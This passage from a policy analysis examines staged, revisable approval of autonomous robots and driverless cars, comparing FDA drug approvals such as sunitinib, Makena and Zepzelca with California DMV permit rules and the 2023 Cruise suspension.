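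A company may not know that its system has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI products rely on a large language model that another firm maintains and can update without notice. Safety cases in aviation and nuclear power assume that a machine's configuration stays the same after certification. If the delivery robot used an outside model to interpret spoken requests from pedestrians, an update to that model could mean the safety evidence no longer applied, even if the robot's maker controlled every change to its own code. The maker would need a contract that fixes the model version, or a test that detects a change before the robots leave the depot.

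### Robots that change themselves

Planned changes and indicators both depend on having distinct versions to compare. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on human-shaped robots that would keep changing after delivery. It describes such a robot by five components: its control policy, perception, memory, task planning, and model of its own body. These components stay fixed as the robot acts from moment to moment, but over hours or months it updates them using its own experience.

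Self-modification makes sense for a robot that has to work for years while its joints wear, its sensors drift and its owner rearranges the furniture, because a robot that couldn't adapt would gradually become less suited to its home. But self-modification undermines each of the methods above.

- A maker can't describe a change in advance if the robot will invent the task that leads to it. Some of the methods in the survey have robots generate new tasks and training data for themselves.
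- A hundred identical robots become a hundred different ones after a year in a hundred homes. The company can no longer add their hours together as evidence about one machine, and an accident with one robot reveals less about the others.
- A robot may forget. Learning to carry trays could make it worse at stopping for a toddler, and an indicator would reveal this only after it had happened often enough to measure.
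- An update to the robot's model of its own body may change how hard it grips or how far it reaches, even when its task and its room stay the same.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that every update pass a check before the robot adopts it. The check would usually run in a world model, a learned simulation of the robot and its surroundings, under human oversight. Only updates that stay within a permitted region would pass. The regulator would then decide on the rule for changing the robot rather than on the robot itself, much as the FDA does with a change control plan. But the result of the check would depend on the simulation, which is least reliable for behaviour the robot has never tried because it is learned from past experience.

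Nguyen and colleagues find serious gaps in current safeguards. Existing systems do not explicitly prevent an update from removing a safety-critical ability, and they largely neglect changes to the robot's body. The survey suggests measuring how often updates make a robot less safe, how quickly it adapts, how much it forgets and what it costs during adaptation, but no standard benchmark for this exists yet. It also reports that designers increasingly put changes into small, removable modules and leave the main model alone. A regulator could require this so that a robot that behaves badly can be returned to its last approved state.

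### Whether a new version resets the evidence

Some critics of gradual approval would say that all these methods rely on evidence that no longer counts. On the strictest view, a new version is a new machine with no record. London and Danks come close to this view when they write that regulators must evaluate an ensemble again whenever any part of it changes. The school-bus fault supports the strict view, because millions of miles on earlier releases did not show what the August release would do. Bishop and colleagues' calculation from past safe operation also assumes that the chance of an accident stays the same.

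Applied literally, though, a reset rule would make evidence almost impossible to collect. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need well over a year on one frozen version to drive the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed for evidence about deaths. If it repaired a fault during that time, it would have to start again. The rule would treat the November correction the same as the August release that made it necessary. A company might also leave small faults unrepaired to avoid losing its record.

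A middle position is to ask how likely an update is to introduce a dangerous fault that tests miss. Suppose the chance is 2% for each update. Ten updates then have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of introducing no such fault, however good the earlier record was. If the chance is 0.2%, the figure is 98%. Old evidence keeps some value in both cases, but how much depends on how well the company tests its updates. An official can estimate that from the history of past updates, but only slowly. By the rule of three, it takes 150 updates without a dangerous fault to show with 95% confidence that the chance is no more than 2%, which is almost three years of weekly releases.

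Better records of how a machine's parts depend on one another could make this less crude. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a written contract for each learning component. The contract states what the component assumes about its inputs and what other components may expect from its outputs, and engineers revise it along with the model, its training data and its operating domain. When one component changes, the company could keep the evidence for parts whose assumptions still hold and repeat the tests for the rest. A contract for Waymo's anti-blocking feature might have recorded that the feature relied on a certain kind of prediction, and the engineers would then have known to retest it in August.

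Zheng and colleagues warn in a research agenda that good results for one model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. So even with good contracts, a regulator has reason to treat the combined system as partly new and to allow an update on a few vehicles before the rest. Waymo already releases its updates in steps. But the early vehicles still have to encounter the contexts that matter. A few cars trying an update in July, for example, would encounter hardly any school buses.

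## What drug approval shows, and where the comparison fails

Drug regulators have also had to judge for decades whether evidence from one setting supports use in another. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that the procedures of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) couldn't be applied directly to software, but they call those procedures an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work. The claim holds if the FDA does add and remove permitted uses as evidence comes in, and if the conditions that make this possible for medicines also exist for machines.

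### One drug, several uses

On 30 September 2026, the FDA withdrew its approval of Zepzelca for adults with metastatic small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. Doctors may still give it with a second drug as maintenance treatment for an extensive form of the same cancer (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). In the terms of dynamic certification, the agency removed one use-context pair and kept another. For a drug, the use is treating a particular disease, and the context includes which patients take it, at what stage and with what other treatment.

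A drug usually gets its first approval after three phases of trials in people. In phase 1, researchers give a small group increasing doses to find out how much they can tolerate. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works against a particular disease. In phase 3, they run a large trial, usually comparing the drug with another treatment or a placebo, to find out whether patients benefit. After approval, the maker keeps reporting what happens to patients, often for years.

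*The Structure of Clinical Translation* (Kimmelman and London, 2015) argues that drug development mainly produces information, because a drug on its own is either inert or poisonous. Doctors need to know the dose, the schedule, which patients benefit and how to manage the side effects. The paper calls this package an intervention ensemble, and London later adapted the idea for vehicles. The paper's main example is the cancer drug sunitinib. The robot equivalents in the table are invented.

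| Stage | Sunitinib | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Two trials tried several doses and schedules. Six patients with three types of solid tumour responded, but leukaemia patients had no lasting response | Find the speeds and loads at which the robot can still stop, on several closed courses |
| Phase 2 | Dozens of trials, each against a particular cancer. Most failed, but two produced large responses | Supervised runs in several kinds of district |
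| First approval | A kidney cancer and a gastrointestinal tumour | Dry suburban pavements in daylight |
| Phase 3 | Large randomised trials confirmed both uses | Measure injuries and near misses in the permitted suburbs |
| Extension | A pancreatic tumour | Suburban pavements after dark |

Sunitinib also shows how hard it is to predict success in a similar context. It failed in large trials against colorectal cancer, even though researchers knew that it blocked enzymes that help tumours recruit a blood supply, and another drug that attacks the blood supply had worked against the same cancer. Pharmacologists were wrong despite having a detailed theory. Officials have no agreed measure of similarity between streets, so they should expect to be wrong when they predict how an autonomous system will perform in a new district.

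### A series of fixed tests

The FDA's list of permitted uses changes, but each change usually depends on a pass-fail test. The designers of a pivotal trial, the trial that supports an approval, choose a primary endpoint in advance, such as how long patients live or how many tumours shrink. Zepzelca lost one of its uses because the LAGOON trial failed to show that patients lived longer.

Bakirtzis and colleagues present dynamic certification as an alternative to prespecified tests. The drug example supports repeated revision, but not giving up criteria set in advance. Drug approval is closer to a series of fixed tests, one for each use, and it keeps much of what people value in guarantees before deployment.

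A dispute over Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease of the blood vessels, shows why the criteria need to be set before the results are known. In April 2026 the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug's approval, according to UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. The agency believes that staff at the original maker learned which patients had received the drug, then selected several to be reassessed for remission. Amgen, which later bought the maker, says that the reassessment corrected a few errors and changed no clinical data, but it accepts that nobody told the FDA. A robot company that could decide afterwards which near misses to count would have a similar opportunity to influence its results.

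Exploration still matters because it determines what the fixed test should be. Kimmelman and London point out that a large trial that fails before anyone has found the right dose and patients rules out only one of many combinations. But exploratory trials are small and often have no comparison group, so they tend to make treatments look better than they are. Sunitinib's response rates fell somewhat in the larger trials. A city that tries robots briefly in twenty districts and picks the five with the best results should expect those five to do worse the following year.

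### Selling a drug before the evidence is complete

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. The agency relies on a surrogate, an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, this is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and it may lose the approval if the trial fails. Accelerated approval is the part of drug regulation closest to dynamic certification, because the company gets permission before much of the evidence exists.

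*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed all 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 1992 and 2022.

| Outcome by August 2024 | Number of uses | Median time since approval |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 (61%) | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 3.8 years |
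| Still awaiting a decision | 34 (20%) | Not reported |

A failure rate of about one in five isn't necessarily a fault, because if every early approval succeeded, the agency would probably be demanding too much evidence beforehand. How long the failures stay on sale matters more, and a quarter of the withdrawn uses stayed approved for more than seven and a half years. The medians also leave out the undecided cases, some of which may take much longer. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, which uses data to August 2025, found that 18 of the 67 American approvals it counted as awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for their trials.

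Withdrawals were also rare for most of the programme's history, with only seven of the 31 in the first 27 years or so and the other 24 in the five years before August 2024. Part of the increase presumably reflects a growing number of approvals. Even so, a legal power to withdraw a robot's approval does not guarantee that the regulator will use it.

Conversion to regular approval can also rest on modest evidence. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials behind these conversions showed that patients lived longer. Of the 35 that reported quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. Some of the other drugs may help in ways that the trials didn't measure, but on a standard European scale the benefit was low in 23 of the 98 trials that could be scored. A regulator of robots could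 make the same mistake by confirming a permit based on the number of emergency stops when the public cares about injuries.

Accelerated approvals tend to be settled sooner when the confirmatory trial starts early. When the trial was already under way at approval, conversion took a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years when it wasn't. For uses that were withdrawn, the median was 3.8 years with a trial under way and 7.3 years without one. Companies with better drugs may start their trials sooner, but the timing itself could plausibly matter too, because a company that is already selling its drug has less reason to hurry. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or start within a set time afterwards. The same law gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals. A city could copy the first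 power by refusing a robot's first permit until the company had set up the monitoring needed for the next decision.

The FDA does turn applicants away. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew an application for accelerated approval of a lung cancer drug after the FDA judged their mid-stage data insufficient (Choudhury, *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy*). Tumours had shrunk in 48.2% of patients in the trial the companies relied on (BioSpace, *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC*).

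### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was an injection intended to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who were pregnant with one baby and had given birth prematurely before. The FDA approved it in February 2011, relying mainly on one trial. Because that trial measured an intermediate result, the agency required a second trial, PROLONG, to confirm the benefit.

PROLONG did not confirm it. In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, and the maker asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The Commissioner and the Chief Scientist then reviewed submissions from the centre and the maker, Covis, along with public comments, the hearing transcript and the presiding officer's report, according to the FDA's announcement of its decision. On 6 April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023), they withdrew the approvals for Makena and its eight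 generic versions (FDA, 2023, Federal Register notice).

The decision was difficult for reasons other than money. Makena had been the only approved treatment for this purpose, as Covis (2023) noted. Robert Califf, then FDA Commissioner, called it tragic that researchers had not yet found an effective treatment. The agency might have kept the drug for the women at highest risk, but it found no evidence of benefit in any subgroup, according to Optum's *FDA announces decision to withdraw Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate)* (2023).

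Makena shows that a regulator can withdraw an approval over a company's objections, but that this can take years after the evidence stops supporting the product. A company waiting for approval loses sales while the agency deliberates, but a company facing withdrawal keeps selling, so procedures meant to make the decision fair also reward the company for contesting it. A legal commentary on JD Supra concludes from Makena's long docket that even manufacturers who don't start their confirmatory trials early will probably have an adequate opportunity to propose solutions before they lose an approval.

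Tavneos could take a similar course. Amgen has sent the FDA a 104-page defence of the drug. The agency must offer a public hearing before it can withdraw the approval, and Amgen could then go to court. Meanwhile the acting director of the FDA's drug centre has linked the drug to eight deaths since it went on sale.

Permits that expire would change the incentive to delay. At a conference on rules designed for revision, reported in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the engineer Granger Morgan recommended sunset dates, after which a rule lapses unless renewed. If a robot's permit for the city centre lapsed after a year without new evidence, the company would lose money by delaying. But renewal could become a formality. The political scientist Kenneth Oye told the same conference that firms like predictable rules and that regulators prefer to keep the standards they fought hard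 to establish.

### Where machines differ from medicines

Sunitinib had two chemical predecessors that failed, one as late as phase 3. When the developers altered the compound, they had a new drug and had to begin again at phase 1, although they kept what they had learned from the failures about the enzymes involved. Drug regulators can require new trials for a new molecule because an approved molecule stays the same for decades, whereas a robot's software may change every few weeks. The FDA's advance approval of changes to AI medical devices is therefore a closer precedent for robots than its approval of drugs.

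Drug trials also usually have better comparison groups. In most phase 3 trials, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Studies of driverless cars have to rely on police records of human drivers, who may travel at other times and on other roads. A city could arrange a fairer comparison for delivery robots by drawing lots each morning to decide which streets get robots and which get human couriers. This would give good evidence of common problems, such as robots blocking wheelchairs, but not of rare injuries. Drug regulators do sometimes accept trials without a control group, as they did for 90 of the 133 pivotal trials behind the accelerated approvals that were later confirmed or withdrawn.

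The most important difference is probably what the evidence has to show. A cancer drug that works helps many patients, so a small trial can detect the benefit. The median pivotal trial in the same sample had 130 patients, which is enough to show that a third of tumours shrink. But by the rule of three, if none of those 130 patients died from the drug, its true death rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The main question for a robot is how often it causes rare kinds of harm, and trials of this size are nearly useless for measuring that.

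The withdrawals reflect this. Of the 31 withdrawn cancer uses, 12 lacked benefit and nine lacked confirmatory data, so safety could have played a part in at most ten. Medicine's record on rare harm is less reassuring. At the 2016 conference, Oye included the thalidomide and Vioxx crises among his cautionary tales of systems that adapted only in name. Accelerated approval is therefore good evidence that a regulator can correct mistakes about whether a product works, but weaker evidence that it can quickly catch a product that occasionally kills. Harm may be easier to detect in robots, because they can record every collision, whereas a doctor may mistake a drug's side effect for the disease.

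Some people would take a release-first approach to drugs, letting companies sell them after phase 1 on evidence of safety alone and find out later what they treat. Kimmelman and London reply that sunitinib looked promising against breast and colorectal cancer after phase 1, so early sale would probably have exposed far more patients to a toxic drug than the trials did. This objection is weaker for delivery robots, because a customer can see whether the parcel arrived. It still applies to hidden dangers, since no customer can tell by watching a robot whether it will injure one in every million people it passes.

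Researchers can limit a drug's dose and the number of people who take it, just as a regulator can limit a robot's speed and the size of its fleet. The limit on numbers is more dependable. In the trial of an antibody called TGN1412, researchers chose a dose 500 times smaller than the one that had affected nonhuman primates, yet all six healthy volunteers who received it became dangerously ill. The animal model was badly wrong, but the harm was confined to six people because no one else in the trial had been given the drug.

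A regulator has less control over a drug once it is on sale. Kimmelman and London cite an estimate that doctors give half of all cancer drugs off-label, meaning for uses the FDA has not approved. In 2005, a team in Ireland gave sunitinib to a patient with thyroid cancer, who responded. Trials began enrolling patients in 2007, and the American Thyroid Association advised doctors to consider such drugs before any of those trials had finished enrolling. So for medicines, the list of approved use-context pairs limits what a company may promote more than what patients take. But a robot's software can keep it inside the permitted suburb, and its maker can remove a street from the permitted area overnight. In this respect, dynamic certification could control machines more tightly than the FDA controls drugs.

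A doctor still has to prescribe a drug for off-label use. London and Danks compare confirmatory testing to the period after a drug goes on sale, when only people trained in its risks may prescribe it. A doctor can weigh those risks for an individual patient and stop the treatment if it goes badly, but nobody does this for the people a robot passes on the pavement.

### People who never agreed to take part

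A volunteer in a drug trial learns the risks, can refuse, and can leave. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who later studied automation at Duke University, has objected that driverless cars give the public no such choice. In the interview *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018), she said that carmakers should not be allowed to use Americans as "guinea pigs" for new technology. London and Danks cite an earlier article of hers when they acknowledge that testing on public roads affects many people who never consented.

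In testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cummings also listed standing water, drizzle, sudden downpours and snow among the cars' limitations, and said they could not follow a traffic officer's gestures. Years later, Waymo recalled its cars over standing water. People on those roads were exposed, without being asked, to a danger that experts had already described.

The objection goes further than London and Danks acknowledge, because consent is part of what makes medical exploration acceptable. In phase 2 trials of sunitinib against cancers that had not responded in phase 1, 4.6% of patients responded and 1.6% died. People with advanced cancer may reasonably accept those odds in the hope of benefiting. A pedestrian gains almost nothing from the delivery of a stranger's parcel, and no city would accept a pilot program that killed 1.6% of the people it affected. Dynamic certification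 can therefore follow the FDA's stages, but not with the level of risk that patients in those stages accept.

Even customers may consent to less than it seems. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, *Do We Need to Upgrade from “Informed Consent” to “Informed Risk” with Autonomous Vehicles?*, an opinion article from the Eno Center for Transportation, warned that consumers may not be clearly agreeing to conditions they have read and understood. Still, a passenger who taps "accept" has chosen to ride, while the pedestrian never chose to be involved.

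London and Danks call the concern legitimate, but argue that laboratories cannot reproduce everything a vehicle will meet, so some learning has to happen among the public. They think the best ethical response is to admit this and give somebody the authority to adjust or halt the experiment in time. The regulator they propose, they say, would somewhat mitigate the problem and would certainly be better than the current system.

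Society has to learn about autonomous systems by using them in public only if it wants them at all. The case for wanting driverless cars is strong if they could prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. It is much weaker for a robot that replaces a courier on foot, since a city could do without it and people would be about as safe. How much risk bystanders should bear therefore depends partly on the use, which is another reason to approve uses separately.

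The authority to stop an experiment is valuable, but medicine does not treat it as a substitute for consent. In December 2025, after more patients than expected had died of lung disease, the FDA halted late-stage trials of the drug that Merck and Daiichi Sankyo later sought to sell early. It let the trials resume in January. The patients in those trials were protected by the FDA's oversight, and they had also agreed to take part.

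Some people will also have been hurt by the time a regulator halts a deployment, and how many depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose each robot passes 200 people a day and a hidden fault injures one person in every 100,000 it passes. Fifty robots would injure someone about every ten days. If the regulator needed 30 days after the first injury to investigate and act, about four people would be hurt. With 1,000 robots and the same delay, the total would be about 61. London and Danks do not say how large the early fleets should be or what should trigger a halt, and their reply depends heavily on both.

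Individual consent is probably too strict a standard for a public street. People already share the road with learner drivers without having agreed to it, and no city could function if every pedestrian had a veto. But learner drivers are supervised, the added risk is modest, and nearly everyone benefits from a system in which people learn to drive. A trial of robots on public streets could meet a similar standard if an accountable body approved it after hearing from residents, if it was little or no riskier than the traffic it replaced, and if anyone it injured would be compensated. Trials should also be spread across neighbourhoods so that the same few don't host them all.

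London and Danks provide some of this. They want public engagement when their regulator sets its safety benchmarks, but they don't give residents a say over particular trials or require compensation. Austin's school district had no power to keep Waymo's cars away during school travel hours, but under their scheme it could at least have asked an agency that had that power. Their reply therefore rebuts the case for releasing first, but it does not fully answer Cummings, because a supporter of prior guarantees can still say that the company should do more of its exploring on private land, with paid volunteers in the robot's path.

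## Driverless-car permits in California

London and Danks want somebody to have the authority to adjust or halt an experiment on public roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has that authority. The federal government lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a company also needs a DMV permit to test or run driverless cars on the state's public roads. The DMV can take the permit away, as it did to Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, in October 2023.

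On 28 April 2026 the department adopted much more detailed rules. A company now earns permission in stages, for specified roads and conditions, and officials can restrict that permission without cancelling it.

### From a test driver to paying passengers

Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must first test its vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble each operational design domain as closely as practicable. It then tests on public roads, first with a trained driver in the seat and later with the seat empty. During these tests it may carry members of the public but may not charge them. With a deployment permit, it can sell rides, deliveries or the vehicles themselves. This sequence closely follows London and Danks's early-phase, transitional and confirmatory stages.

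Each step has a minimum mileage. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the figures for the two testing phases, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives those for later changes.

| Step | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles (10,001 pounds or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Road tests with a driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
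| Road tests without a driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Each later change to what a deployment permit covers | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

These thresholds are fixed, and the ones for cars are low. A clean record over 50,000 miles rules out only very dangerous cars, and companies with testing permits together drive that far about every two days. They drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

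The thresholds also measure distance driven rather than driving performance. A company must report its collisions, hard braking and stalled vehicles from the previous year, but no set number of crashes automatically disqualifies it. It must spread the miles throughout the intended domain, but it does not have to look for the situations its car is most likely to handle badly, which is the exploratory half of what Bakirtzis and colleagues propose.

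Much therefore depends on the safety case, which California now requires. The law firm Covington contrasts this with federal practice, where publishing a safety assessment is voluntary and NHTSA neither approves nor comments on it. California's safety case must include 14 elements, among them the expected fleet size, the likely hazards, how testing covers unidentified dangers, and how the company investigates incidents.

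The company must also describe its remote assistance, including what the assistants can see, how they are trained, and the average and longest delays on the connection. The assessment therefore covers the people who advise the car, as the school bus case in Austin suggests it should. But the company doesn't have to report how often the assistants give a wrong answer.

The California DMV receives a description of the safety case, but not all the evidence behind it. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. It can ask for more and bring in outside experts.

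The department can grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Covington points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". One official could accept a risk as high as the average driver's, while another could accept only a tenth of that. A numerical limit would treat applicants more equally, but 50,000 miles of driving would be too few to check whether a system met a strict one. The rules do define "imminent hazard", which triggers emergency action, as a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the department restricts or stops operations before it can finish investigating.

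### What a permit lists

In its application, a company describes the operational design domain and any conditions its vehicles can't handle reliably, such as fog, black ice or construction zones. It must certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside that domain. It also tells local authorities which roads it will use, on which days and at what times. This information describes the context in a use-context pair.

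The DMV restricts how driverless vehicles are used mostly through general bans. For example, they may not move household goods, haul oversize loads or carry liquids in bulk. Heavy trucks may carry ordinary freight, but only on specified routes. They must stay off local roads with a limit of 25 mph or less unless the road is on a direct route between depots or other non-residential sites. This comes close to London and Danks's distinction between a truck on fixed routes and an identical truck on city streets.

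Seven changes require a company to amend its deployment permit:

1. adding or changing the level of automation;
2. driving on a new type of road;
3. raising the top speed by more than 15 mph;
4. entering a new area;
5. removing a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in fog;
6. adding a make or model of vehicle;
7. changing the days or hours of operation.

For each amendment, the company submits an updated safety case, drives the extra test miles and pays a fee of $3,275. The company cannot make the change until the department approves it.

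This is how dynamic certification would widen a permit, except that California requires the same test distance however large the change. A taxi company needs 25,000 test miles whether it is adding Sunday mornings or freeways. The speed rule is also lenient. A car approved for 35 mph could go up to 50 mph without an amendment if nothing else on the list changed, even though its energy in a crash would roughly double.

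The most important omission is that a new software release does not trigger an amendment, as a new make of car does. A release like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses would therefore need no approval. The department's draft testing rules would have made companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its main elements. The department dropped this requirement after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the paperwork burdensome. The objection was reasonable for companies that update their cars every few weeks, but the department could have narrowed the requirement to, for instance, any change in how a car responds to children or emergency vehicles.

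In each testing phase, truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the required 500,000 miles in other states if the conditions there are the same as or comparable to those in California. The department compares road type, speed and lane use, climate, and signs and markings. These factors are a rough measure of how similar two contexts are, and they leave out how local people drive and walk.

### Cruise in San Francisco

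The DMV decides whether driverless vehicles may use the roads, while the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may charge passengers for rides in them. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had opposed the expansion, partly because driverless cars had got in the way of fire crews.

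A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that was answering an emergency call. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night while officials investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran her over and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath the car. It tried to pull over to the kerb, which is often the safe response to a fault, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

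Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video. According to the department, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging that followed. Officials learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video on 3 October.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Staff had decided to rely on the video to show the dragging and did not point it out. The firm did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive the regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

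On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the department had in effect moved it back a stage. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations throughout the United States.

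In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. It estimated that a similar collision might otherwise happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the higher rate, one every 10 million miles, a 50,000-mile test would have had about a one-in-200 chance of revealing the fault.

Cruise later resumed some testing with drivers but never got its driverless permits back. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. The suspension contributed to that decision by keeping Cruise's cars from earning fares for over a year while Waymo expanded.

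### What withdrawal depended on

The regulator first needed information it could trust. If the department's account is right, it spent eleven days assessing the crash without knowing about the dragging, the most important fact. It then took another eleven days to act. Because the order was based on both danger and misrepresentation, the case does not show whether the department would have acted as firmly on the dragging alone.

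Companies have a motive to be selective about what they disclose, and fines did little to counter it in Cruise's case. Federal and state authorities fined Cruise about $2.1 million in total for its failures to disclose, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Losing the permits was a far heavier penalty, so companies have a stronger reason to be candid when a regulator is willing to suspend a permit.

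The 2026 rules give the DMV other sources of information. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The department can also demand details after a credible report from a local agency or the public. Companies with deployed vehicles must report their mileage every quarter, which fills part of the gap left by federal crash reports.

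Each vehicle must record its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The recording rule does not cover the seconds after the first impact, when the Cruise car dragged the woman. The department can ask for footage from after the impact, and a safety case must describe how the company collects crash data, but a duty to record until the car has come to rest and the scene is clear would be simpler and more dependable.

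The California DMV also needed legal power to impose restrictions short of suspension. The fleet reduction in August 2023 depended on Cruise's agreement, because the old deployment rules formally allowed the department only to suspend or revoke a permit. A regulator with only those powers may hesitate to act on a moderate problem. The new rules let the department reduce a fleet's size in a particular area, bar driving on certain roads or in certain weather, cut the hours of operation, or require a person in the vehicle. These powers allow it to impose a school-hours limit like the one Austin's school district requested but had no power to require.

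Partial limits work best when a fault occurs only in particular conditions. The Cruise car's mistake could have happened on almost any street, so barring the cars from one district or one type of weather would have protected few people. Halving the fleet again would only have halved the public's exposure to the fault. Putting a driver back in the car was the partial measure most likely to help, and separate permits made that possible even under the old rules.

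The department ordinarily gives a company 30 days' notice before restricting or suspending its deployment permit. If the company asks for a hearing within ten days, the department must hold one before the order takes effect, and if the decision is late, the order is postponed. As with Makena, the company can keep operating while a slow procedure continues. If the department finds an imminent hazard or a misrepresentation about safety, it can act immediately, before any hearing, but must then offer one within 21 days of a request. It can also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall that concerns their automated driving system. Recalls like Waymo's could therefore lead to a suspension, though the department doesn't have to impose one.

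One of the ordinary grounds in the deployment rules allows the department to act if it has any other good reason to find an unreasonable risk, but it refers to risk from the company's "testing". That wording appears to be left over from the testing rules, and a company could argue that it doesn't cover a commercial service.

Regaining a permission is easier than gaining a new one. To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data describing how it has corrected the problem, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. A company that lost its night-time hours after a crash could get them back without any new test miles, while a company asking for the same hours for the first time would need 25,000. The department could still insist on more evidence, but the rules would be stronger if they required it.

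Testing permits last two years, but a deployment permit lasts until the company surrenders it or the department suspends or revokes it. This is the opposite of the sunset dates that Morgan recommended, because the department has to find a reason to intervene and the company never has to justify its permit again.

Finally, the department needs someone who can understand the evidence. In the Cruise case, the human driver caused the first impact, but officials had to recognise that the software's behaviour afterwards was the more worrying fault. Safety cases will be harder to assess, since they cover machine learning, cybersecurity and remote operations as well as driving. Even the FAA lacked enough specialists to judge the 737 MAX's software independently. If an outside expert charged $200 an hour, the $3,275 application fee would pay for about 16 hours of work. The department may have other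 funding, but the fee alone can't pay for a serious review.

### Objections from companies, cities and unions

Carmakers complain mainly about delay and cost. Covington warns that permit changes bring extra mileage, safety-case and paperwork requirements, so companies may have to plan technical or commercial changes around the regulator's schedule. Some companies also objected that the required safety case is broader than the industry's usual definition, and that outside reviewers might see confidential information. The department kept the broad definition and said contracts would require the reviewers to keep such information secret.

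An established company could finish the 25,000 miles of driving in less than two weeks with twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day. The review could take longer, because the department has 30 business days to say whether an application is complete and another 30 to list its deficiencies. For a small change, such as an extra hour in the evening, that may be more scrutiny than the risk warrants. It would make sense to scale the required evidence to the size of the change.

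Truck developers welcomed the rules, which ended a ban on driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. A Kodiak executive said the rules let innovation proceed under strong state oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026) reported that Aurora was also encouraged, while Waymo said only that it was reviewing the final text.

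San Francisco's transport agency thinks the state relies too much on what companies say about themselves. In comments on a late draft, it predicted that every applicant would say its cars deal properly with police and firefighters (SFMTA, 2025). But officers reported that cars drove around them when they tried to close a road. During motorcades, police had to park a motorcycle in front of each driverless car to keep it still. Emergency crews had waited up to 90 minutes for a company to send someone to a disabled car.

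Companies must certify that staff will answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. SFMTA wanted them to report their actual answer times every month, and suggested that a company with a poor record should have to improve it before adding cars or entering new territory. This proposal fits dynamic certification well because it would have tied expansion to measured performance in service. The adopted deployment rules still rely on the company's certification.

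The agency also asked for mileage broken down by county and large city, but the adopted rules require each vehicle's total without where it drove. Officials can therefore calculate a crash rate for California, but they can't calculate one for San Francisco from these reports alone. This weakens any attempt to approve driverless cars one place at a time.

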